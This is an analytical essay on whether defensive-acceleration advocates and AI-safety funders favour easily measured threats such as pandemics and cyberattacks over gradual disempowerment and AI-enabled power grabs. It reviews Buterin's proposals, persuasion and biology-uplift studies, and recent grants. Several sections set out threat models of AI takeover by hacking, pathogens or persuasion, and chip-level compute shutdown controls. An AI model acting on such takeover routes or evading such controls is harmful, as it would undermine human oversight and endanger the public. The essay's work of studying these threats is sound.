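# Legibility and tractability bias in choosing which AI threats to defend against

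## Defensive acceleration and the charge of bias

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a philosophy of technology whose followers want to speed up inventions that favour defence over attack and spread power rather than concentrate it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, named it in 2023, and people who work on vaccines, clean indoor air, computer security and online fact-checking have since adopted it. Many of them, including Buterin, worry that an advanced AI system, or someone using one, could release an engineered pathogen or disable the computers that society runs on, and much of what they build and fund would blunt such attacks.

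Critics suspect that biological and cyber threats get funding because they are convenient. An outbreak is easy to picture and measure, and a donor who fears one can fund a laboratory. Other threats are much harder to picture, measure or fund defences against, such as a government handing its decisions to software one office at a time, or a small group using AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would once have needed. If convenience determines what gets funded, society could build strong defences against the wrong threats. A fair assessment of this charge has to start with what d/acc covers, which is much more than biosecurity and cybersecurity.

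### What Buterin proposed

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) came out a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress, while a movement with a similar message, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, was gaining followers. Buterin shares much of their enthusiasm. He dwells on the rise in life expectancy over the last century, and he thinks that even a ten-year delay to technology in general would do great harm. But he disputes that the pursuit of profit will steer technology somewhere good by itself, and argues that people have to choose its direction deliberately. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved so much because decades of worry about the climate moved engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

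Buterin wants to steer technological progress towards defence. The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending with the technology available at a given time. He uses "attack" broadly, for acts against other people's interests that those people feel a need to answer. Where defence is easy, fewer people die and less gets destroyed. He puts at least as much weight on a political benefit: people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong protector, so open and decentralised government has a better chance of lasting. His examples are Switzerland and the anarchist societies of Zomia, an upland region of Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott wrote about, both of which have mountains to protect them. The Eurasian steppe, which has no such barriers, is his opposite case. A historian could no doubt find exceptions to these illustrations, but Buterin's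 whole philosophy depends on them because they connect defence with political freedom, supporting his hope that easier defence also makes tyranny harder.

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, already had the idea of "differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin tells them that d/acc is a re-branding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

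He sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and splits each again, which gives four domains:

- *Physical defence* concerns large objects. Buterin thinks its most underrated part is resilient infrastructure. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so tools that let people live without long supply chains count as defence.
- *Bio-defence* concerns very small ones, above all airborne germs. It takes in air filters, cheap rapid tests, early detection of outbreaks, open-source vaccines and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting air. Buterin wants the world to get from the start of a pandemic to vaccines that people can make locally, all within a month.
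- *Cyber-defence* deals with attacks where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, as when a thief breaks into someone's digital wallet. Examples are hardened operating systems, secure chips inside phones, and cryptography that lets a user prove a fact ("I am a citizen of this country") without revealing anything else.
- *Info-defence* deals with cases where people cannot so easily agree on that, such as misinformation. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, the feature on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

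Bio-defence had a head start over the other domains because it had funding before d/acc had a name. The money came through CryptoRelief and Balvi, which grew out of an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. Balvi pays for far-UVC research, air-quality monitoring, vaccines and much else on the list above, and requires its grantees to publish their work as open source. Start-up investors followed. When 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, interviewed Buterin, it also advertised a "def/acc" programme at the firm Entrepreneur First. Founders would get twelve weeks of living expenses while they looked for partners and ideas, the firm would get an option to invest $250,000 in each company, and founders would then get twelve more weeks of help with fundraising. A team that makes air sensors fits this programme well, but it is harder to see how someone who wants to keep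 human judgement inside a tax office would.

Info-defence is the part of d/acc closest to politics, and Buterin admits to forcing some things into the category. Tools such as pol.is, which finds points of agreement between groups that disagree about most things, help well-meaning people reach a decision but do not really defend them against anybody. He still wants these tools and suggests they could make the governance of institutions working on AI more democratic.

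Some technologies are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) considers the rule that a technology is offensive if one group can use it to kill another. He observes that a group can kill by withholding a vaccine, but that this obviously doesn't make vaccines offensive. Buterin grants that some technologies are both offensive and defensive, but thinks the principle still holds. It probably does for an air filter, but the label for a persuasion tool or an AI that advises ministers depends much more on who holds it.

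### How would an AI take over?

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) addressed the objection he had found most compelling. People in AI safety had told him that building defences is fine if strong AI is 50 years away, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. On that schedule, the world would also have to slow the dangerous technology down, and his first essay had said little about how to do that.

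He now offers two ways. The milder one is legal liability, under which whoever causes harm with an AI can be sued. He would place it mainly on users, since they decide what the AI does, and then on the companies that run or develop the models, because a user may be too poor or too anonymous to pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he would also hold liable the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into in the process of causing catastrophic harm, which would give everyone with a server or a gene-synthesis machine a reason to secure it.

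If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a capability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. In one version, each industrial-scale AI chip would carry a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the signatories could not switch off one country's machines and spare another's. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from the rules they write.

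Both proposals, he says, have holes and only buy time. What a supercomputer can do today, a laptop will probably manage about five years later. Something more lasting has to be in place by then, and at this point he asks how an AI would take over the world if it did. His map has three takeover routes (causal paths by which AI systems, or people using them, could end up in lasting control), each with its own defence:

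| How the AI takes over | What stops it |
|---|---|
| It hacks our computers | Cyber-defence |
| It creates a super-plague | Bio-defence |
| It convinces us to trust it, or to distrust each other | Info-defence |

The first two are attack routes, which depend on a hostile act. Persuasion, the third row, is harder to place because a population that an AI has talked into trusting it might hand over power peacefully. It therefore partly covers institutional threats, which work through a gradual or lawful-looking transfer of power in governments, firms, markets and media. But if companies and ministries replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper, people may lose their influence over how society runs, even if everyone involved understands what is happening and nobody has hacked, infected or fooled anyone. The map has no row for this outcome, called *gradual disempowerment*, or for an AI-enabled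 power grab, in which a person or small group seizes control using AI in place of human helpers.

Still, this was a short list in a long essay, and Buterin had thought about such things. In 2023 he had written that his "basic fear" was of AI letting a 500-person political elite, "or even a 5-person board", keep tight control of a whole country. He had also described how armies of robots would remove the check that reluctant soldiers place on a dictator. His remedy was decentralisation, which he has continued to advocate. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* covers his essay "Balance of power", published on 31 December 2025, in which he treats protection against concentrated power as a key to safe technological progress and asks every serious project to plan for its own decentralisation as carefully as for its funding. a16z's *Who Controls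 AI Acceleration* (2026), his debate with the e/acc advocate Guillaume Verdon, also covered concentrated power.

D/acc does consider institutions, so the stronger charge of bias concerns its emphasis. Its concrete defences, the ones with products and teams behind them, mostly address attacks, while its response to the worry about elites and boards consists mostly of principles. The idea of an offence-defence balance also assumes an attacker, so it is less useful when power shifts through contracts, budgets and statutes, or when the people who abuse power already hold office.

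### The charge, premise by premise

No single published text appears to make the whole charge against d/acc by name. Several writers supply parts of it, usually while discussing something else. Put together, the parts run like this:

1. Attention and money follow a threat's legibility (how readily the people who decide can understand it and check claims about it), its vividness (how easily they can picture it as an event) and its fundability (whether there are identifiable teams, budgets and milestones to pay for).
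2. These qualities are poor guides to how much each takeover route adds to the total risk.
3. Therefore an extra dollar would do more good against neglected institutional threats than against pandemics and cyberattacks.

The first premise restates an old complaint about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easy to see. Its nearest source in writing on AI is Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for decades, argues that problems which company leaders and policymakers find hard to understand are also more likely to be overlooked by researchers and funders "and hence neglected". He writes about AI safety problems in general and does not discuss pandemics or hacking. He presents the link as a plausible tendency and offers no data.

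Buterin himself provides the best evidence on fundability. His 2025 essay discusses how to pay for public goods, which benefit very many people but lack an obvious business model. He reports a common criticism of quadratic funding, a scheme he helped to develop in which the number of small donors counts heavily, that the money goes to applications people see every day and none reaches the obscure software underneath them. He also cites a well-known study in which people would pay roughly $80 to save birds, whether the number saved was 2,000 or 200,000. He proposes a mechanism in which jurors answer small comparative questions (did project A or project B contribute more to C?) instead of large ones. A critic can fairly reply that donors to civilisational defence may have the same weakness he sees in software donors. But this inference from a neighbouring field shows only how the bias could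 arise, and evidence from the grants would still be needed to show that it did.

Dai makes a stronger claim than the first premise needs. He reasons that if leaders can see that a safety problem is open, they will hold an AI back until somebody solves it. Solving it therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time for the problems that leaders cannot see, so work on the most legible problems may have little value or even do harm. This argument applies only weakly to d/acc. A far-UVC lamp cleans hospital air regardless of its effect on when the next model is released, and few AI companies are delaying launches until ventilation improves. Dai also attaches a condition that people who make the charge of bias tend to omit. He writes that work on obscure problems is worth more, "all else being equal, such as tractability".

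The second premise has the weakest support. To defend it, a critic would need at least a rough estimate of the danger from each kind of threat, and the people who study the institutional threats say they don't have one. Rose Hadshar, who wrote a profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours, published a companion post, *New 80k problem profile*, on what she wishes the field understood better. She includes the relative importance of deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", in which states and firms lose their reason to invest in people once AI does the work. If specialists cannot rank the institutional threats against each other, nobody can confidently rank the whole group above a pandemic. For the same reason, funders have no grounds for assuming that attacks make up most of the risk. Even if a critic showed that donors chose bio-defence for bad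 reasons, it could still be the right choice.

The material on the third premise concerns neglectedness, or how few resources a threat already receives. 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration* concludes that the problem is important and neglected enough to warrant much more effort. A LessWrong post with the same title says "far too few people" are working on the subject and names three groups that do most of the work, including the author's own. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and tens on many other risks. However, the same guide calls engineered pandemics far more neglected than climate change, which gets over ten times the investment, so pandemic defence looks well resourced only in comparison with even more neglected problems.

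None of these authors tells donors to move money out of pandemic or cyber defence. 80,000 Hours even advises most people, for now, to bear power concentration in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. The critics themselves added the "therefore" in the third premise. It holds only if money spent on institutional threats would reduce them, which the first two premises don't establish.

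Two objections that do name d/acc are easy to confuse with the charge of bias. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists the likelihood that offence will dominate, which would devalue defensive acceleration. If he is right, defences against germs and hackers will fall short because attackers outpace them, however well anyone chose the threats. Nielsen complains that d/acc "does not address the increasing division" between people who have agency over technology and people who don't. His objection is closer to the charge of bias, since it identifies a slow shift of power that a list of defences can miss. But Nielsen attributes the omission to d/acc's roots in technocratic capitalism and doesn't discuss vividness or ease of funding.

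Defenders of the present emphasis have two main replies. One is that tractability, meaning how much additional resources would reduce a threat, is a good reason to prefer one threat over another, so a donor who picks pandemics because vaccines and air filters work is choosing well. The other is that diffuse institutional threats may offer nothing concrete to fund, in which case they are neglected more because credible projects are scarce than because funders failed to look.

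## What makes a threat easy to see, measure and fund

An engineered pandemic is a convenient threat for a donor in several ways. Almost anyone can picture it, epidemiologists can count cases, and vaccine laboratories can take the money. These advantages are separate, even though the word "concrete" could cover them all, and each would direct money somewhat differently. A threat can have any mixture of five properties. The charge of bias has already introduced legibility, vividness and fundability. Legibility depends on who is deciding, since a virologist can check a claim about airborne transmission but a software entrepreneur would have to trust it. The fourth property is *measurability*, which is whether anyone can express the threat, or progress against it, in numbers that track it. Even a precise number doesn't count if it changes for other reasons.

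The fifth, tractability, is the only one that concerns results. A threat can meet all the others, so that donors can understand it, count it, imagine it and find someone to pay to work on it, but their money may still achieve nothing.

### How the properties come apart

Most people can picture a coup, with tanks outside parliament and a general on television, but it is much harder to say what a donor should fund to prevent one. The people best placed to stop a coup are the officers, judges and civil servants who might refuse an order. They already have employers, and a charity can't easily pay them to disobey.

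Persuasion is close to the opposite, because a slow change in a population's views is hard to notice, but researchers can measure persuasion rather well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something neutral.

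AI moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. It also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Most of its advantage seems to come from volume. When limited to human typing speed and about 50 words a message, the AI only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

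In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

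These are good measurements of a single conversation, but they can't be used to predict how many such conversations will take place, who will pay for them, or whether rival persuaders will cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that few people outside a paid survey will sit through fifteen minutes of political argument. A donor who wanted to know how far AI persuasion threatens democratic government would have a precise measurement of one factor and would have to guess most of the others.

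One of the most important numbers about AI and pandemics is much less certain than the threat's reputation for being measurable suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The 153 participants, who had very little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a real laboratory, with safety training but no teaching. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy.

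Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed all three parts, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI is useless to a would-be bioterrorist. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be far harder than they expected. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

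Other results from the same trial suggest that AI may have helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. A pooled analysis, which they ran after seeing the results, estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate) to 2.62 (a large benefit). Hong and colleagues warn against using any of these results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and their users keep improving, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old. Even a perfect estimate for beginners would not measure the threat from trained virologists and state laboratories.

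Work on a threat can also be easy to fund when nobody has shown that the threat is tractable. BioWatch, a programme that the US government started in 2003, runs air samplers in large cities to detect germs that terrorists might release. It has equipment, contractors and an annual budget, all of which make it easy to fund. In *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the department in charge lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. The samplers may work, but after twelve years of funding nobody had established that they would detect an attack.

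### Five threats compared

The scores in this table are rough judgements, and a well-informed person could move most of them up or down a step. The tractability scores are the least certain.

| Threat | Legibility | Measurability | Vividness | Fundability | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | High | Medium: doctors can count infections, but nobody can count the chance of a deliberate release | High | High | Medium to high: clean air helps even against unknown germs |
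| Attack on infrastructure | Medium: specialists can test a defence, but most donors can't | Medium: engineers can count weaknesses they know of | High | High | Medium: engineers fix holes and attackers look for new ones |
| Mass persuasion | Medium | High for one conversation, low for a society | Low | Medium | Uncertain |
| AI-enabled power grab | Medium: easy to understand, but plotters hide their plans | Low | High | Low to medium | Uncertain |
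| Gradual disempowerment | Low | Low: an office can count automated decisions, but no agreed number tracks lost influence | Low | Low | Uncertain |

Pandemics and infrastructure attacks are easy to see, measure and fund by almost every criterion, as critics of d/acc would expect. The other threats differ surprisingly in which criteria they meet. If donors mostly favor vivid threats, they should already worry a lot about coups and hardly at all about persuasion. If they favor threats that can be measured, they should worry more about persuasion than coups. If they favor threats that are easy to fund, they will neglect both power grabs and gradual disempowerment, but the reason may be a shortage of projects to fund. Saying only that donors prefer "concrete" threats doesn't specify which of these patterns to expect.

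Gradual disempowerment does badly on every property that might attract a donor, so the charge of bias fits it better than any other threat. The charge is also hardest to prove in this case, because there are no numbers for the threat. Donors may overlook it for that reason, and critics have no figures to show that donors were wrong to do so.

### The drunkard's search and the legible forest

Critics who accuse funders of looking "under the streetlight" are referring to an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the dark but searches for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the joke to research in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He complained that what he called "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in behavioural science, where people studied whatever they had the means to study.

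Kaplan also defended the drunk, which people who borrow the phrase tend to leave out. He thought it could be sensible to look first in an unlikely place if searching there is easy, because the search may quickly rule that place out or leave the searcher better prepared to look elsewhere. By this reasoning, the best order of search depends on how hard each place is to search as well as the chance of finding something there, and the drunk is wrong only if he refuses to search beyond the lamplight.

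The streetlight joke fits threats imperfectly. It has one set of keys, and the audience knows they are somewhere else. A society faces several dangers at once, so a donor who pays for clean air in hospitals has done something worthwhile even if a larger danger is harder to see. The useful question for a funder is how long to keep spending on visible threats as the easy discoveries run out.

This sense of "legibility" comes from James C. Scott, the anthropologist whose work on Zomia supplied Buterin with one of his examples. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott described how governments reorganised people and land so that officials could count, tax and conscript, for example by introducing permanent surnames, standard weights, and maps that showed who owned each field. One of his main examples is the scientific forestry that began in Prussia and Saxony in the eighteenth century. Officials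 wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, so foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees did very well, but later ones did worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety that had kept the soil healthy, none of which their ledgers recorded.

Scott accepted that a state needs legibility to vaccinate people or look after the poor. He blamed the great planning disasters, such as Soviet collectivisation, on four things together: legibility, planners with far too much faith in their own science, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. A philanthropic foundation has at most the first two, since nobody has to accept its money.

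His forest is still a useful warning, because the foresters overlooked what they couldn't count and then remade the forest to suit the ledger. Grant applicants can do something similar to their own plans. A group that wants to help a ministry keep human judgement in its decisions may instead propose a benchmark, because a benchmark has a delivery date and a score. The funder approves a reasonable application and never learns about the project the group wanted to do, so a review of the funder's rejections wouldn't reveal the loss.

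### How a donor judges a threat

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the *availability heuristic* in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, they asked whether K appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose the first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but K is more common as the third. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found the same effect with danger in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, where people overestimated deaths from tornadoes and murder and underestimated deaths from diabetes and strokes.

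A donor who remembers Covid can easily imagine another outbreak. She may take that ease as a sign that an outbreak is likely, and therefore as a reason to fund pandemic defence. She has no comparable memory of gradual disempowerment, because it does not happen on a particular day. This plausibly explains some donors' choices, but it cannot explain everyone who funds pandemic defence. Some effective altruist funders were supporting the work years before Covid, when few people in rich countries remembered a serious pandemic.

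*Scope neglect* is a separate failing, in which people barely adjust their answer when the size of a problem changes. The standard example is a bird study that Buterin cites in *d/acc*. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds full of waste oil. They gave each group a different number of birds, but the sums people offered hardly changed. Kahneman and others later suggested that people were pricing a mental picture, probably of one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that this picture was much the same whatever number they had heard.

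The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that people in the bird study also heard what share of all the birds was at stake, and that even the largest number was only about 2%. Someone who paid attention to the percentages might reasonably have thought that all three problems were small. Other studies have found at least some response to scale, so the bird study probably overstates how much people ignore it.

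If the explanation in terms of mental pictures is even partly right, though, donors would give similar amounts to prevent a bad epidemic and the end of civilisation, provided they pictured the two alike, and would give little against a threat they couldn't picture. Effective altruists know this literature well, and they multiply probabilities by numbers of people partly to correct for the problem. But the correction needs numbers, so it works best for threats that somebody has already measured.

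### How a funder judges a project

A professional grantmaker who looks beyond how vivid a threat is may still choose the pandemic project, because she has to justify her choice to someone else before the work begins, using a written plan. The plan for a trial of air filters can specify the number of classrooms, the budget, and a count of infections at the end of the year. A project to work out how a ministry could rely on AI and keep the ability to overrule it will probably change direction several times, so its organisers can't promise much in advance. She can defend rejecting this project and each similar one that follows, and her foundation could end up with no projects of that kind without anyone there having decided to exclude them.

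This matters more when a foundation has more money than its usual applicants can spend well. It then loses more by missing good projects that don't fit its application forms than by funding useless ones, which is the bigger risk when money is short.

Grantmakers also have reason to prefer fields where success is visible, because feedback helps them improve and they need successes to show their employers. A funder of mosquito nets can watch malaria rates in the villages it serves and learn which grants worked. A funder of research on political institutions can count papers, citations and meetings with officials, but can learn very little from them about whether anyone has become less able to seize power.

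Concern for reputation can also limit which projects get funded. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks this happened at Open Philanthropy, the large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He described how in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a 2025 podcast episode that Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted. By the hosts' account, Habryka believes that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fund Good Ventures supplies most of the foundation's money, became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because the foundation's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

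If Habryka is right, the filter would exclude some safe projects because their safety takes ten minutes to explain. Work on political power seems more likely to be excluded than work on ventilation, since almost any project about who should hold power will look partisan to somebody. But the hosts call the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode and sent a written response instead. A reader's comment on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* also collected earlier remarks in which Moskovitz rejected "PR risk" as "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He said he also had to ration energy, attention, stress and political influence, which were more limited than his money. He had stopped explaining particular decisions because people used each explanation to attack him, and said he would "choose to be less legible instead".

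In Austin Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between the two men, Habryka considers a rich donor who has no time to follow the money and must hand it to someone else, in a field where results are "much less legible than market feedback". (Chen warns that an AI edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what they meant.) Habryka argues that the donor's adviser will be strongly tempted to recommend grants that sound good to someone who thinks about them only briefly. He complains that Longview, which advises large donors, has had to pick grants that "look credible and legible", and says this often removes 99% of the impact. He offers no calculation for that figure, which is best read as an expression of his annoyance.

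Habryka also complains about the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety work. SFF makes quick "speculation grants" to tide organisations over until its slower main round. According to Habryka, it abruptly stopped these grants for all advocacy organisations, which delayed money for about 25 of them. He guesses that the delayed money totalled between $3 million and $10 million. This example is the closest of his to institutional threats, since advocacy groups try to change laws. But he describes a delay rather than a refusal, and he is the only source for the account.

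Habryka has a stake in the argument because Lightcone Commons, a grant programme he announced in 2026, competes with the funders he criticises. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the programme, with Moskovitz among its first backers, so the reputational barrier must be weaker than the podcast might suggest.

Even a funder unconcerned about its reputation has limited staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post, staff at Coefficient Giving write that they expect to direct around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work in 2026, and that they had to close a call for proposals because they lacked the people to run it alongside other work. Suppose that an established laboratory wants $5 million, a new group with an unusual idea about government wants $100,000, and each application takes a week to assess. A grantmaker with a billion dollars to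 place will start with the laboratory, even if she thinks the new group's idea is better.

This is a reason for the bias to persist, but the shortage of grantmakers is disputed. One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* objected that SFF moves millions of dollars with evaluators who study the field for only a month or two. The reader argued that either the work is easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to manage it, or it is hard and SFF is doing harm. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that the foundation's needs vary and that some of its roles require years of experience. Legibility also depends on the reader, and a biological threat that is supposedly legible can be obscure to some evaluators. Habryka criticises SFF for expecting every evaluator to read every application, and says that someone who can't judge "this weird biodefense stuff" should be able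 to skip a few.

Letting the public choose what to fund wouldn't obviously help. Buterin reports in *d/acc* that critics of quadratic funding call it a popularity contest in which teams have to put a lot of effort into campaigning. The obscure software that loses out at least has programmers who know it exists and can point to what would break without it. People who work on slow changes in how a government makes decisions would find it harder to campaign.

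### Why funders can't do without legibility

Funders have a good answer to much of this criticism. Anyone who gives away another person's money owes that person an account of it, and the account has to include claims that an outsider can check. If nobody can evaluate a project, outsiders can't tell whether it is brilliant, worthless or fraudulent.

Relaxing the demand for legibility can replace one bias with another. Habryka observes that rich people who can't tell which strangers to trust often let someone they already know well direct their giving. Buterin describes a similar tradeoff at Optimism, a blockchain project that asks a small group of experts to reward useful work after it is done. Popularity matters less there than in quadratic funding, but close personal ties to the experts matter more. An unknown group with a good idea about keeping governments accountable might do worse under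 such a system than under one based on written applications. Written criteria at least let rejected applicants see what the funder values and argue that it weighs the criteria wrongly.

Habryka still favors legibility in some cases. He praises the charity evaluator GiveWell for letting donors follow its reasoning and check its evidence, and he thinks this is one reason Moskovitz later trusted the same people with far larger sums. GiveWell had the advantage of recommending charities whose results it could count, but a funder could be similarly open about an uncertain bet on institutions. It could publish why it expects the bet to succeed, what would change its mind and when it will review the decision. Writing this takes hours that grantmakers say they don't have, and it invites the kind of public argument that led Moskovitz to explain less. The easiest way for a busy funder to be accountable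 is therefore to choose projects that need little explaining.

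## Where defensive money and effort go

If funders prefer threats that are easy to explain, their spending should lean towards pandemics and cyberattacks. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 do lean that way, but the headline figures make the pattern look clearer than it is. The largest sum is mostly discounted software, and one of the largest grant totals covers four different areas.

### The OpenAI Foundation

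The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. A New York Times report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), valued that stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the Gates Foundation has. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and *AI resilience*, its name for preparing society to cope with the risks of AI.

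The resilience programme belongs to Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. In mid-2026 Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, named four initial areas:

- *Bio-resilience* covers engineered pandemics. Zaremba wants defences that work against any germ, such as protective equipment, clean indoor air and early detection of outbreaks, and he wants to make dangerous materials and expertise harder to get.
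- *Cyber-resilience* is mainly for important organisations that can't afford the security large companies buy.
- *AI model safety* includes independent bodies to evaluate models and research on keeping them under human control.
- *AI's impact on young people* starts with independent research on learning, development and relationships.

Zaremba writes that these areas lie "at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact". That criterion excludes gradual disempowerment, because it is slow and no grant could stop it this year. It doesn't exclude an AI-enabled power grab, which could happen soon. Preferring near-term risks is also different from preferring legible ones. A donor can sensibly start with whatever might go wrong first, and Zaremba expects the programme to expand to other areas over time. But he doesn't estimate the size of any of these risks, so readers can't tell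 whether he compared pandemics and hacking with institutional threats before choosing the programme's areas.

His historical examples suggest how he pictures resilience. He lists fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet as technologies that reshaped society, but he works through only fire and electricity. Their dangers were physical, and people reduced them partly by installing hydrants, insulated wires and circuit breakers. He also credits institutions such as building codes and independent testing bodies. The printing press is a harder case, since it helped to spread the religious conflicts that divided Europe for generations, and no device could have protected people from those. On its home page, the OpenAI Foundation describes the resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions". Applicants with plans for courts or parliaments would find little encouragement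 in that wording.

The work on young people is a weaker example of this bias. Zaremba wants to fund it because families, schools and governments lack good evidence, so he is unlikely to have chosen it because it is easy to measure. The subject is still vivid, since most parents can picture a teenager confiding in a chatbot.

Zaremba reported that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He didn't divide the total between the four areas, so it isn't proof of a bias towards pandemics and hacking. Model safety could account for a lot of it. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI itself gave that amount to a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Zaremba promised to publish the grants soon, but in early October the Foundation's home page still linked to his post as the latest news of the programme.

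In December, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, again with no breakdown by programme. TMTPost attributes these figures to a tax filing that covers only 2025, so they probably came from another source.

The $25 billion pledge needs similar care because it covers both resilience and medicine, and medicine has the larger announced grants so far. The Foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences in April 2026. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in additional funding for scientific datasets. That makes at least $225 million for research on disease, compared with about $130 million for all four resilience areas. Some of the data may help in a pandemic, but the grants are meant to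 find treatments for illness in general.

### Defence paid for in software

The largest figure for cyber-defence is the $1 billion that OpenAI the company committed on 3 September 2026 to a programme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical support. The programme starts with American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits.

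According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), these organisations can use the tools to review old code, find the most serious weaknesses, and develop and test fixes. OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre through which American public bodies share information about cyber threats, to give an initial group of defenders hands-on help.

This could do a lot of good, since a small water utility can't hire the security staff that a large bank can. But $1 billion in subsidised access isn't the same as $1 billion in grants. OpenAI sets the price of its own tools, so it has a lot of control over how large its gift appears. A utility can't use the discount to replace its ageing pumps or hire an engineer, and it may become a paying customer when the discount ends.

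Much of the recent support for biosecurity takes the same form. In October 2026 the UK government put £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million, but Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that their share consists of credits and model access rather than cash.

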